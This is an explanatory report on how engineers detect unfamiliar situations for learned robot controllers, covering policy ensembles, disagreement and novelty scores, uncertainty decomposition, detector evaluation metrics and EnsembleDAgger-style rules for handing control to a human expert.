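# Detecting unfamiliar situations for a robot controller with policy ensembles and novelty estimators

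## Why a learned robot controller needs to notice unfamiliar situations

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a program that engineers train on examples of a task instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes in observations such as camera images, the arm's position and often a written instruction, and returns the next action or the next few actions. A policy can work well in scenes that resemble its training examples and badly in others, and its output looks much the same in both cases. Engineers therefore run a detector alongside the policy that raises an alarm when the scene looks unfamiliar. One common design uses an ensemble, which is a set of policies trained for the same job with different random starts, data samples or data orders, and measures how much their outputs differ. Another uses a novelty estimator, a model that scores how unlike the training data an observation is.

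### A bowl, a plate and three changes

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl could be anywhere on the table, but the plate was always in the same place. The policy received the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", images from a wrist camera and a camera overlooking the table, and the gripper's pose. It learned this task and two similar ones from 100 demonstrations each.

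After training, someone may bump the table camera so that it shows the scene from a slightly different angle, a pan may appear beside the plate, or the instruction may change to "set the bowl down on the dish". In each case the policy still returns an action and the arm carries it out. When Römer and colleagues ran their arm with unfamiliar objects on the table, such as fruit or a pan, it succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts across the three tasks.

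Simulation allows far more trials. In LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, a simulated arm carries out household tasks from written instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters these tasks by moving cameras, rearranging objects, rewording instructions and making four other kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent from *LIBERO-Plus*, Römer and colleagues, and *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of newer policies.

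| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 70.4 | 61.0 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 | Fei and colleagues |
| SmolVLA (long tasks only) | 79 | 34 | 64 | 6 | Römer and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 79.1 | 83.9 | *RoboSeed* |

Policies have improved since 2025, but they still struggle when the camera has moved. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of all altered LIBERO tasks but only 60.9% of those with a moved camera, where its best competitor scored about 15 points higher. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), eight policies together succeeded in 45% of attempts at the largest camera displacement. An extra object on the table tends to do less harm. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, and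 success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the policies kept 78% of their normal success rate with a distractor object in the scene and 33% with part of the camera view blocked.

A policy can score well on reworded instructions because it ignores the instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction and found that its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to repeat the motion for the original object. A robot arm with such a policy, asked to put a cup on the plate, might put the bowl there instead, moving as smoothly as usual.

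### How imitation learning leaves gaps

Policies like these come from imitation learning. People operate the robot to perform the task, and software records what the robot observed and what the operator did at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network (about 550 million in SmolVLA), until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded action.

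An observation is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A bowl in a position that no demonstration used is still in-distribution if demonstrations used many positions around it, while a plate at the far end of the table is OOD. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that engineers often cannot tell whether a scene is inside a modern policy's training distribution, or whether it is in a part of that distribution with too few examples to support reliable behaviour. A change that looks trivial to a person may cause a failure, and the failure may be abrupt.

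A policy's own mistakes can produce an OOD scene, just as a bumped camera can. In the bowl task, the arm moved for one second before the policy received new images, and an attempt took roughly 11 to 33 such rounds. If the gripper closes a centimetre off the rim and tilts the bowl, the next images show a tilted bowl, which the demonstrators hardly ever produced. The next action is then likely to be worse than the last, and the scene after it even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error. Its cause is covariate shift, which means that the observations during use follow a different distribution from those in training, although the right action for any given observation stays the same.

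Skilled demonstrators widen the gap between the training data and the situations a robot meets, because a demonstration that goes well contains no recovery. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the missing recoveries matter. An operator watched a policy at work, took over when it started to go wrong, and steered the arm back. These short corrections were then added to the training data. In a task that involved putting a pen in a box, with a camera on the arm, a policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 20 corrections succeeded in all ten trials, while one trained on 40 full demonstrations succeeded in six. Ten trials are few, but the policy trained with corrections also did better at scooping rice and folding trousers.

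### Vision-language-action models and flow matching

SmolVLA and similar models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Their developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text, and add a part that generates motion. The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together. In the bowl task, each chunk held 30 actions, or two seconds of motion. The arm carried out the first 15, and the policy then produced a new chunk from fresh observations.

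Many recent VLAs generate their chunks by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise $x_0$, with as many numbers as the chunk has, and moves it step by step along a learned velocity field $v_\theta$:

$$x_{s+\Delta s} = x_s + \Delta s \; v_\theta(x_s, s, o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\theta$ denotes the weights, and $s$ runs from 0 at pure noise, $x_0$, to 1 at the finished chunk, $x_1$. Training blends noise with a demonstrated chunk, $x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the field predicts the difference $x_1 - x_0$. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies a SmolVLA that takes ten steps to turn noise into 50 actions of seven numbers each. Different noise leads to a different chunk, so a single policy can return several motions for the same scene.

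### Why one policy's output is a poor warning

That procedure runs the same way whether or not the scene is familiar. Its ten steps produce a chunk of commands for a picture of a bowl, and they would also produce one for a picture of a car park. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that flow-matching policies provide no measure of how far to trust their commands.

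Drawing many chunks from the policy and measuring their spread is not enough to identify an unfamiliar situation, because a wide spread can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. For example, the plate stood in the same place in every bowl demonstration, so the demonstrations don't show whether the arm should go to the plate or to that spot on the table. A few demonstrations with the plate elsewhere would resolve this. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from several valid choices, and more data does not remove it. If some demonstrators grip the near rim of the bowl and others the far rim, a thousand further demonstrations will still include both grips. A robot should perhaps ask for help when it is unsure about the plate, but it only has to pick one of the two grips.

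A standard formula, which Römer and colleagues also use, separates the two. Write $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, $a$ for the action chunk and $D$ for the training data:

$$\text{epistemic} = H\big[p(a \mid o, D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(a \mid o, \theta)\big]$$

The first term is the spread of actions after averaging the predictions of all the weight settings that fit the data. The second is the average spread of actions under each setting, which is the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the disagreement between the predictions of plausible settings. A single policy has only one setting to average over, so the two terms are equal and their difference is zero in every scene, familiar or not.

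The spread of a single policy's sampled actions can still happen to rise in unfamiliar scenes. Keller and colleagues compared ten simulated tasks, seven of which were at first missing from the policy's training data. The policy's actions spread more widely on those seven, and ranking the tasks by spread correlated at 0.64 with ranking them by number of demonstrations. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, when every task had some, that correlation fell to 0.21, while a score based on disagreement between two policies still reached 0.82. An engineer who relied on the single policy's spread would have had a usable signal at the start and lost most of it later, without being able to tell from the spread values when this happened.

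### Two questions a detector can answer

One policy's actions do not contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar situation. Engineers have built some detectors that check whether several policies agree on what to do, and others that check whether the training data contains anything like the current scene.

If the plate in the bowl task is moved, one ensemble member may steer the robot toward the plate and another toward the plate's old position. This raises their disagreement, which measures how much their outputs differ on the same observation. A novelty estimator compares the new image, or the network's internal representation of it, with the demonstrations, and should also give a high score. If the tablecloth changes instead, the novelty score may rise just as much because the image is new, but the members may all still output the same correct movement.

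Some older papers on robots that call for human help use "novelty" for the variance of an ensemble's outputs. This report uses "disagreement" for any measure that compares several policies and "novelty" for a score that does not, because the two can diverge, as in the tablecloth example.

### Unfamiliar scenes, failures and danger

Neither question is directly about whether the robot is about to fail. The arm with fruit and pans on its table succeeded in more than half of its attempts, so an alarm at every new object would have interrupted 85 successful runs. Keller and colleagues found that mild noise in the camera images clearly raised one of their unfamiliarity scores but did not measurably reduce the success rate. A robot can also fail in familiar situations. In one simulated test by Römer and colleagues, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 20% of its runs at pushing a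 T-shaped block into place, under the same conditions as in training.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) distinguished failure from unfamiliarity in their evaluation by sorting attempts, or rollouts, into four groups by whether the robot succeeded and whether the researchers had altered the scene. A score that predicts failure should be higher for failures in ordinary scenes than for successes in altered ones, while a score that only tracks unfamiliarity will tend to be higher for the successes in altered scenes.

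The success rates in the table above don't measure how often a policy would hurt someone or damage equipment, because they record only whether the arm completed the task. An arm can complete its task dangerously, for example by hitting someone's hand while moving the bowl to the plate. Some failures are also more dangerous than others. Agia separates erratic failures, in which the arm switches between conflicting motions and may hit something, from failures in which it stalls or drifts without progress. An erratic failure calls for a fast stop, while a stalled arm is usually less urgent.

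### How researchers score a detector

Most tests compare alarms with task failures. The true positive rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, and the true negative rate is the share of successes that raise none. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on successful and failed attempts, so a detector can't score well by always giving the same answer. Of the 152 attempts with new objects, 85 succeeded, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 56% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. Plain accuracy is more misleading when one outcome is rare. SmolVLA failed on 94% of the simulated tasks with reworded instructions, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right on 94% of them. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues left those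 tasks out of their detector test because of this imbalance. None of the three measures accounts for timing. An alarm at any point in a failed attempt normally counts as a detection, even after the bowl has fallen to the floor.

These rates depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three failed runs score 9, 6 and 2, and two successful runs score 5 and 1, there are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

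The definition of a bad case varies between studies, and sometimes within one. Keller and colleagues report that disagreement between two policies distinguished strongly paraphrased instructions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.95. In another of their experiments, on LIBERO's standard scenes, the bad cases were failed runs of the same task, and the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.55.

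## How an ensemble of policies is trained and its disagreement measured

Keller and colleagues' disagreement score compared two policies, but most ensembles have about five members. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a typical one for *ThriftyDAgger*, a method by which a robot asks a person to take over. Their simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A person demonstrated this 30 times, producing 2,687 observation-action pairs. Hoque and colleagues trained five small networks on these pairs, each for 2,500 steps with 100 pairs per step. Each network took in 51 numbers describing the scene and returned five that controlled how the gripper moved, turned, and opened or closed.

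### Sources of difference between members

Each member of the ensemble starts training with its own random weights, so it is a different function from the outset. Each member also receives its batches of examples in its own random order, and every batch changes the weights in a slightly different direction.

Bootstrap resampling gives each member its own version of the data as well. From $N$ pairs, the software draws $N$ at random and puts each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a given pair appears at least once is

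$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

With 2,687 pairs, each member therefore trains on about 1,700 different ones.

Bootstrapping can make every member of an ensemble worse because each one loses about a third of the data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) popularised ensembles of neural networks for measuring uncertainty. In its experiments, bootstrapping reduced performance, and random initial weights with shuffled data were enough. Hoque and colleagues still used bootstrapping.

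Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much resampling the training data adds to epistemic uncertainty. They trained image and text classifiers on many reweighted versions of the same data, and on each version they trained a group of networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets both the initial weights and the data order. For 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, the epistemic uncertainty due to resampling was 11% as large as the part due to the seed. For 900 images of skin lesions, the smallest dataset, it was 66% as large. For the other two datasets it was 30% and 37%. Robot tasks often have only a few dozen demonstrations, so bootstrapping may be more useful there than it was for Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, although Jain and Bates tested no robot policies.

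### Why members agree near the data and differ elsewhere

If the networks are large enough and train for long enough, all members output actions close to the recorded ones at the recorded observations, and therefore close to each other. For an observation unlike any in the data, each member's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate from what it learned.

A policy with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that in every demonstration the plate stands on a place mat, and that the mat's position varies. The policy receives the plate's position $x_1$ and the mat's position $x_2$, and outputs where the gripper should go:

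$$a = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In the demonstrations, the two positions are always equal and the gripper always goes to that shared position, so any weights that add up to 1 reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. The table shows two ensemble members during training and then with the plate off the mat.

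| Member | Starting weights | Trained weights | Output with plate and mat at 0.5 | Output with plate at 0.9, mat at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The two members give identical outputs when the plate is on the mat, and their outputs differ by 0.20 when it is off the mat. Bootstrapping alone would not have produced this difference, because the plate is on the mat in every resampled dataset. If both members had started from the same weights, they would also have ended with the same weights.

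Disagreement also depends on whether the members' initial differences survive training. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training. In this example, even slight weight decay would, with long enough training, bring both members to weights of about 0.5 and 0.5. Both would then send the gripper to 0.70 while the plate was at 0.9, and they would show no disagreement.

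A large network has many weight settings that fit the same data. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), ensembles are usually thought to work because members trained from different seeds end up in separate regions of good weight settings, with poor settings between them. Members that share weights may never reach separate regions. BatchEnsemble, for example, saves memory by giving all members one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. The survey cites evidence that BatchEnsemble's members compute nearly the same function.

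If engineers build five vision-language-action models (VLAs) by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network, most of the weights start out identical, and only the newly added part that generates motion starts with random weights. The five policies may then handle an unfamiliar image in much the same way.

### The variance score

Hoque and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the members' actions. For $M$ members that each output an action of $d$ numbers, with $a_{m,j}$ the $j$-th number from member $m$ and $\bar a_j$ its average over the members, the score is

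$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(a_{m,j} - \bar a_j\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the state of the scene, and "Novelty" is Hoque and colleagues' name for disagreement.

Take five members whose actions have two components, sideways and forward movement. In a familiar scene they output:

| Component | Member outputs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00004 |
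| Forward | 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |

For the sideways component, two members are 0.01 away from the mean and three are exactly on it. The squared distances add up to 0.0002, and dividing by five gives 0.00004. The forward component has the same variance, so the score is 0.00004. In an unfamiliar scene the outputs might be:

| Component | Member outputs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
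| Sideways | 0.30, −0.10, 0.05, 0.25, 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| Forward | −0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The score is now 0.014, which is 350 times as high. The average action, 0.10 sideways and 0.05 forward, is a small, ordinary movement, so an engineer who saw only the average would have no reason to worry.

The score depends on the units of the action. If one component is in millimetres and another in metres, the first will dominate the average, so engineers normally scale all components to a similar range. Averaging can also hide a disagreement that affects only one component. If the action has five components and the members agree on everything except how far to turn the gripper, the score is only a fifth of the variance in that component.

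### Separating disagreement from noise

The members above each output one action. A network can also output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for each action component, where the variance describes how much the demonstrated actions scatter around the mean. To train it, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2}{2} + \frac{(a - \mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action. A large predicted variance makes errors cheaper in the second term but costs more in the first, so the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the actual scatter.

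The law of total variance then splits the ensemble's overall uncertainty into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(\mu_m - \bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first part is the mean of the members' variances, and the second is the variance of their means. If each member predicted a variance of 0.010 for sideways movement in the unfamiliar scene, the total would be 0.010 + 0.023 = 0.033. If the demonstrators had moved at very different speeds in a familiar scene, the members might all predict a variance of 0.030 and nearly the same mean. The total would be almost as high, but more demonstrations would do little to reduce it.

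This divides uncertainty in the same way as the entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty, but measures spread with variance. Hoque and colleagues' score contains only the epistemic part, averaged over the components. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed on a small noisy dataset that the variance between networks that don't predict $\sigma_m^2$ is a poor estimate of total uncertainty. This is acceptable for detecting unfamiliar scenes, because the alarm should not depend on the missing aleatoric part.

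Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the division depends on the model and its inputs. If a policy has no camera view of the plate, variation in where demonstrators put the bowl looks random. With a second camera that shows the plate, the policy could learn to predict that variation.

### A comparison with a Gaussian process

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets a learning robot act only when an ensemble's variance is low and the robot's action is close to an expert's. The paper tested whether this variance rises away from the data, as it should, by comparing it with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions and updates them with the data. A Gaussian process's uncertainty is small at the data points and grows with distance from them according to an explicit formula, but calculating it requires a lot of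 computation when there are many examples and many inputs.

Each method had only eight samples from which to learn a wavy function, a sine wave plus a second one with four times the frequency and a fifth of the height. Menda and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with ten networks that each output a single value, ten networks that also predicted a variance, and one network with Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and uses the spread of its outputs as the uncertainty.

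Both ensembles looked more like the Gaussian process than dropout did. Each of the ten simple networks needed 300 passes through the data, while the other two methods needed 2,400 passes per network. The simple ensemble therefore needed 3,000 passes in total, about as much training as the single dropout network.

The evidence for this similarity is modest, because Menda and colleagues judged it by eye on one function without noise. They also rescaled each method's uncertainty to the same total as the Gaussian process's, so the test compared where uncertainty was high, not how large it was. An alarm also depends on where uncertainty is high, because engineers can set its threshold to suit the scale of the scores.

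### The Bayesian reading

The Gaussian process is a Bayesian method, and researchers have argued about whether an ensemble is one too. Bayesian statistics treats the weights $\theta$ as unknown and describes them by a posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, which gives more probability to settings that fit the data $D$ and agree with assumptions made beforehand, called the prior. A prediction averages over all settings:

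$$p(a \mid o, D) = \int p(a \mid o, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(a \mid o, \theta_m)$$

Computing the integral exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the ensemble approximates it with the sum on the right, which uses $M$ trained weight settings instead of all possible ones.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian, but *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that it approximates Bayesian averaging and that its members converge as data accumulates, as the posterior does. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) shows that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if its prior is learned from the training data. However, that prior puts all its probability on a few weight settings, which is a very strong assumption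 for a network with millions of weights.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), the members of an ensemble follow the posterior for linear models, such as the plate-and-mat policy, but not for standard neural networks. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) adds that it is hard to judge in practice how well an ensemble approximates the posterior.

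Jain and Bates justify the ensemble without treating it as Bayesian. They prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, an ordinary ensemble's estimate was 84–98% as large as the part of the bootstrap estimate due to random seeds, and it ranked the test examples in almost the same order. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true relationship and that the data determine the model's weights uniquely. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

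A disagreement of 0.014 therefore does not correspond to a known probability that the action is wrong. Comparing disagreement values can show that one scene is less familiar than another, but engineers need test runs to learn which values go with failure.

### Adding a fixed random function to each member

In the plate-and-mat example, the members disagreed only because their starting weights differed and training preserved the difference. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to preserve such differences deliberately. They argued that bootstrapping cannot represent uncertainty about things that never appear in the data. Earlier work had relied on random initial weights for this uncertainty, as *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) points out.

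Osband and colleagues give each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes. The member's output is the sum

$$g_k(x) = f_{\theta_k}(x) + \beta\, p_k(x)$$

where $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trainable network and $\beta$ sets the strength of the random part. Training adjusts $\theta_k$ until the sum fits the data, so the trainable network learns to compensate for the random one at the observations in the dataset. Elsewhere it has no data from which to learn the right compensation, and the random functions continue to push the members apart.

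This solves the problem with weight decay. Member A's starting weights, 0.5 and 0.1, can serve as its fixed part. Training then adds 0.2 to each, and weight decay acts only on the added part. Member A still ends at about 0.7 and 0.3, and still disagrees with member B when the plate leaves the mat.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that the method draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on data with fresh random noise added. The proof does not extend to deep networks. They tested deep networks on exploration problems, in which a simulated agent has to search for rewards it has never received. Each ensemble member was a value network, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. In one task, the agent earned a reward only if it made the right choice at every one of $N$ steps, so random exploration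 needed about $2^N$ attempts. They tried values of $N$ up to 60, and only ensembles with the random functions solved the task at the larger values. In a second task, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and none of the other methods earned any reward.

These results show that the added functions keep members different where data is missing, but not that the difference identifies scenes where a robot will fail. The random functions contain no information about the task, and engineers still have to choose $\beta$. The members may agree everywhere if it is too small, while too large a value may cause the trainable networks to fit the demonstrations poorly.

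### Ensembles of value functions

Policies in an ensemble can disagree about which action to take even when value networks agree that the robot will succeed. If half of the policies would grip the near rim of a bowl and half the far rim, their actions differ widely, but value networks might all rate both grips highly because either one gets the bowl onto the plate. The value networks would disagree if the bowl were made of an unfamiliar material and only some of them predicted that it would slip. A low value does not imply disagreement, since all the networks can predict that the robot is about to fail.

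Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, used such an ensemble to decide whether a policy trained in simulation was ready for another environment. They collected data from the normal simulation and from one with altered physical properties, such as a different mass. On the normal data, the value networks trained as usual. On the altered data, an extra term in the loss penalised each network for predicting close to its usual training target:

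$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Q_i - y_i \rVert^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the network's prediction, $y_i$ is the target and $\delta$ sets the range of the penalty. The networks' predictions were therefore similar on normal data but diverged on altered data. Danesh and colleagues then measured the variance of the predictions on a small dataset from the new environment. If the variance was too high, they made the simulation more varied and continued training.

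This method trains the members to differ in the conditions chosen for the altered data, rather than leaving those differences to chance. The penalty doesn't directly make them differ under changes that nobody simulated. Value networks also need a reward for each step, or at least a record of which attempts succeeded, and plain demonstrations often include neither.

### Ensembles that predict the next state

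In a third kind of ensemble, each member predicts the next state from the current state and the planned action. High disagreement means the training data contained too little about the effects of that action in that state. The policy itself can be a single network of any type, since the ensemble only checks its actions.

Tytarenko (2024), in *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics*, trained five such predictors for a simulated robot arm that fed a person, washed them in bed, moved their arm or scratched an itch. The state was fewer than 100 numbers, which is much easier to predict than a camera image. The score summed the spread of the five predictions across all the numbers in the state, and the robot stopped when the score passed a threshold set by hand.

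One version used only the latest state and action, and another used the whole run so far. Halfway through the maximum time, the AUROC for distinguishing failures from successes was 0.81 for the first version and 0.92 for the second on feeding, but only 0.64 and 0.66 on bed bathing. By the end, the second version reached at least 0.93 on every task, but the length of the run may have helped it, because failed runs always used the full time and most successful ones finished earlier.

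*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that ensembles of this kind remain common in robot learning, but that the errors of learned prediction models tend to rise late in a run and when the robot touches something, even if nothing is wrong. A detector based on next-state predictions might therefore raise an alarm whenever the gripper closes on the bowl. It might also miss the mistake when the arm moves smoothly through empty space toward the wrong plate, because every ensemble member can predict the next position accurately.

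### How many members are enough

A score from a few members is a rough estimate of the one that a very large ensemble would give. If the members' outputs follow a normal distribution, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from $M$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

If the members' actions are normally distributed, the relative standard error of the ensemble's sample variance is 141% for two members, 71% for five, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Averaging the variance over several action components reduces this error if the components vary independently.

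In the worked example, all five members gave a score of 0.014 in the unfamiliar scene. With only two members, the score would be between 0.0006 and 0.025, depending on which two were used. Even the lowest of these scores is ten times the highest that any two members give in the familiar scene, so two members are enough to distinguish these scenes. Two members would be much less reliable at distinguishing scenes whose true scores differed by a factor of two.

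Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks per ensemble by default, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe diminishing returns beyond that number. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, five networks together 19.1% and ten 18.7%. These error rates measure the quality of the combined prediction, not of the disagreement score, which may keep improving with more members. Menda and colleagues used ten networks for a simple pendulum and five for a simulated running robot to save time, and noted that larger ensembles estimate uncertainty more accurately.

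Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the random error in the score. With weight decay and no fixed random functions, a hundred copies of the plate-and-mat policy would all send the gripper to 0.70 when the plate was at 0.9, so their disagreement would still be close to zero.

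## Why disagreement is read as a sign of danger

High disagreement among the policies suggests that the demonstrations left it unclear what to do in the current scene. It does not by itself mean that the robot is about to hit something. In EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues argued for a link between disagreement and danger because they wanted to keep a robot safe while it was learning.

EnsembleDAgger builds on DAgger, a training procedure that repeats two steps. First, the policy in training, here called the learner, shares control of the robot with an expert, and software records what the expert would do in every state they reach. Then the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. When the learner acts, the robot reaches states that the expert would have avoided, and the expert's labels show the learner how to act there, but the robot may also crash. In standard DAgger, a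 weighted coin toss decides at each step who acts, so the learner sometimes carries out a disastrous action. Menda and colleagues wanted a rule that lets the learner act as often as possible while keeping failures rare.

### From familiar to safe

Close to a wall, a robot can afford only a small departure from the expert's action, while in open space it can afford a large one. If the software knew the distance to the wall, it could decide on that basis who should act. Menda and colleagues looked for a substitute that works when nobody has told the software what the dangers are. Their argument has four steps:

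1. Experts keep a margin from failure, so their demonstrations contain few states close to it.
2. A state unlike the demonstrated ones is therefore more likely to be close to failure.
3. Disagreement is low in states that resemble the demonstrations and high in states that don't.
4. Disagreement can therefore stand in for closeness to failure.

The second step infers danger from unfamiliarity, and an invented example shows how strong that inference can be. Suppose a robot can get into 1,000 different states, of which 100 are close to failure, and the demonstrations cover 450 of the safe states but only 5 of the dangerous ones. About 1% of the 455 familiar states are dangerous, compared with about 17% (95) of the 545 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar state is about 16 times as likely to be dangerous as a familiar one, but about five out of six unfamiliar states are still safe.

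### Two rules for handing over control

Menda and colleagues compared two rules for deciding when the learner may act. Write $\bar a$ for the average action of the ensemble's members, $a_E$ for the expert's action and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the members' actions. The discrepancy rule lets the learner act if

$$\lVert \bar a - a_E \rVert^2 \le \tau$$

and the doubt rule lets it act if

$$\sigma^2 \le \chi$$

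where $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds that the engineer chooses. EnsembleDAgger requires both conditions.

Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced the discrepancy rule in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, as part of a method called SafeDAgger. Applying the rule exactly requires the expert's current action, which is available during training but normally not when the robot is at work. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network to predict, from the policy's own image features, whether the gap would exceed the threshold. They tested it in a car-racing simulator, where the expert was a program with access to the positions of all the cars. A policy trained only on demonstrations drove without fault when this network could switch control to the expert, which it did 11% of the time in traffic. However, the network is itself a learned model and may be wrong in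 unfamiliar scenes. The doubt rule needs only the members' actions, so it works the same way with or without an expert.

Menda and colleagues also objected that, even when an expert is present, the discrepancy rule's single threshold is too strict in some places and too lenient in others. A gripper moving through free space can deviate far from a person's action without harm, but the same deviation can ruin a grasp, as Hoque and colleagues also point out.

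The learner may also match the expert by chance. On a graph of force against the robot's position, the learner's curve is extrapolated wherever it has no data, and it may cross the expert's curve there. The gap between them is zero at the crossing, so the discrepancy rule gives the learner control, but the learner's force is wrong as soon as the robot moves on. The members of an ensemble extrapolate differently, so their curves are unlikely to all meet at that point, and the doubt rule would usually leave the expert in control.

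### The pendulum experiment

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated inverted pendulum. Its state is just two numbers, the angle and the speed of rotation, so they could map every state and mark where each rule let the learner act. The expert was a formula that brought the pendulum to rest at a target position, and the learner was an ensemble of ten networks. The pendulum's motor had limited force, so even the expert could not recover from some states.

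Either rule can be made more cautious by changing its threshold, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Menda and colleagues therefore adjusted both thresholds before each round so that the two rules let the learner act in an equal share of the map, and they increased this share each round.

The doubt rule let the learner act only in states close to those in the training data. The learner took the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over and supplied new examples. The discrepancy rule let the learner act in states scattered across the state space, many of them in dangerous regions where learner and expert agreed by chance. In familiar regions, it rarely let the learner leave the expert's path, so the new data added little. After training under the doubt rule, the learner could bring the pendulum to rest on its own from a much larger set of starting states.

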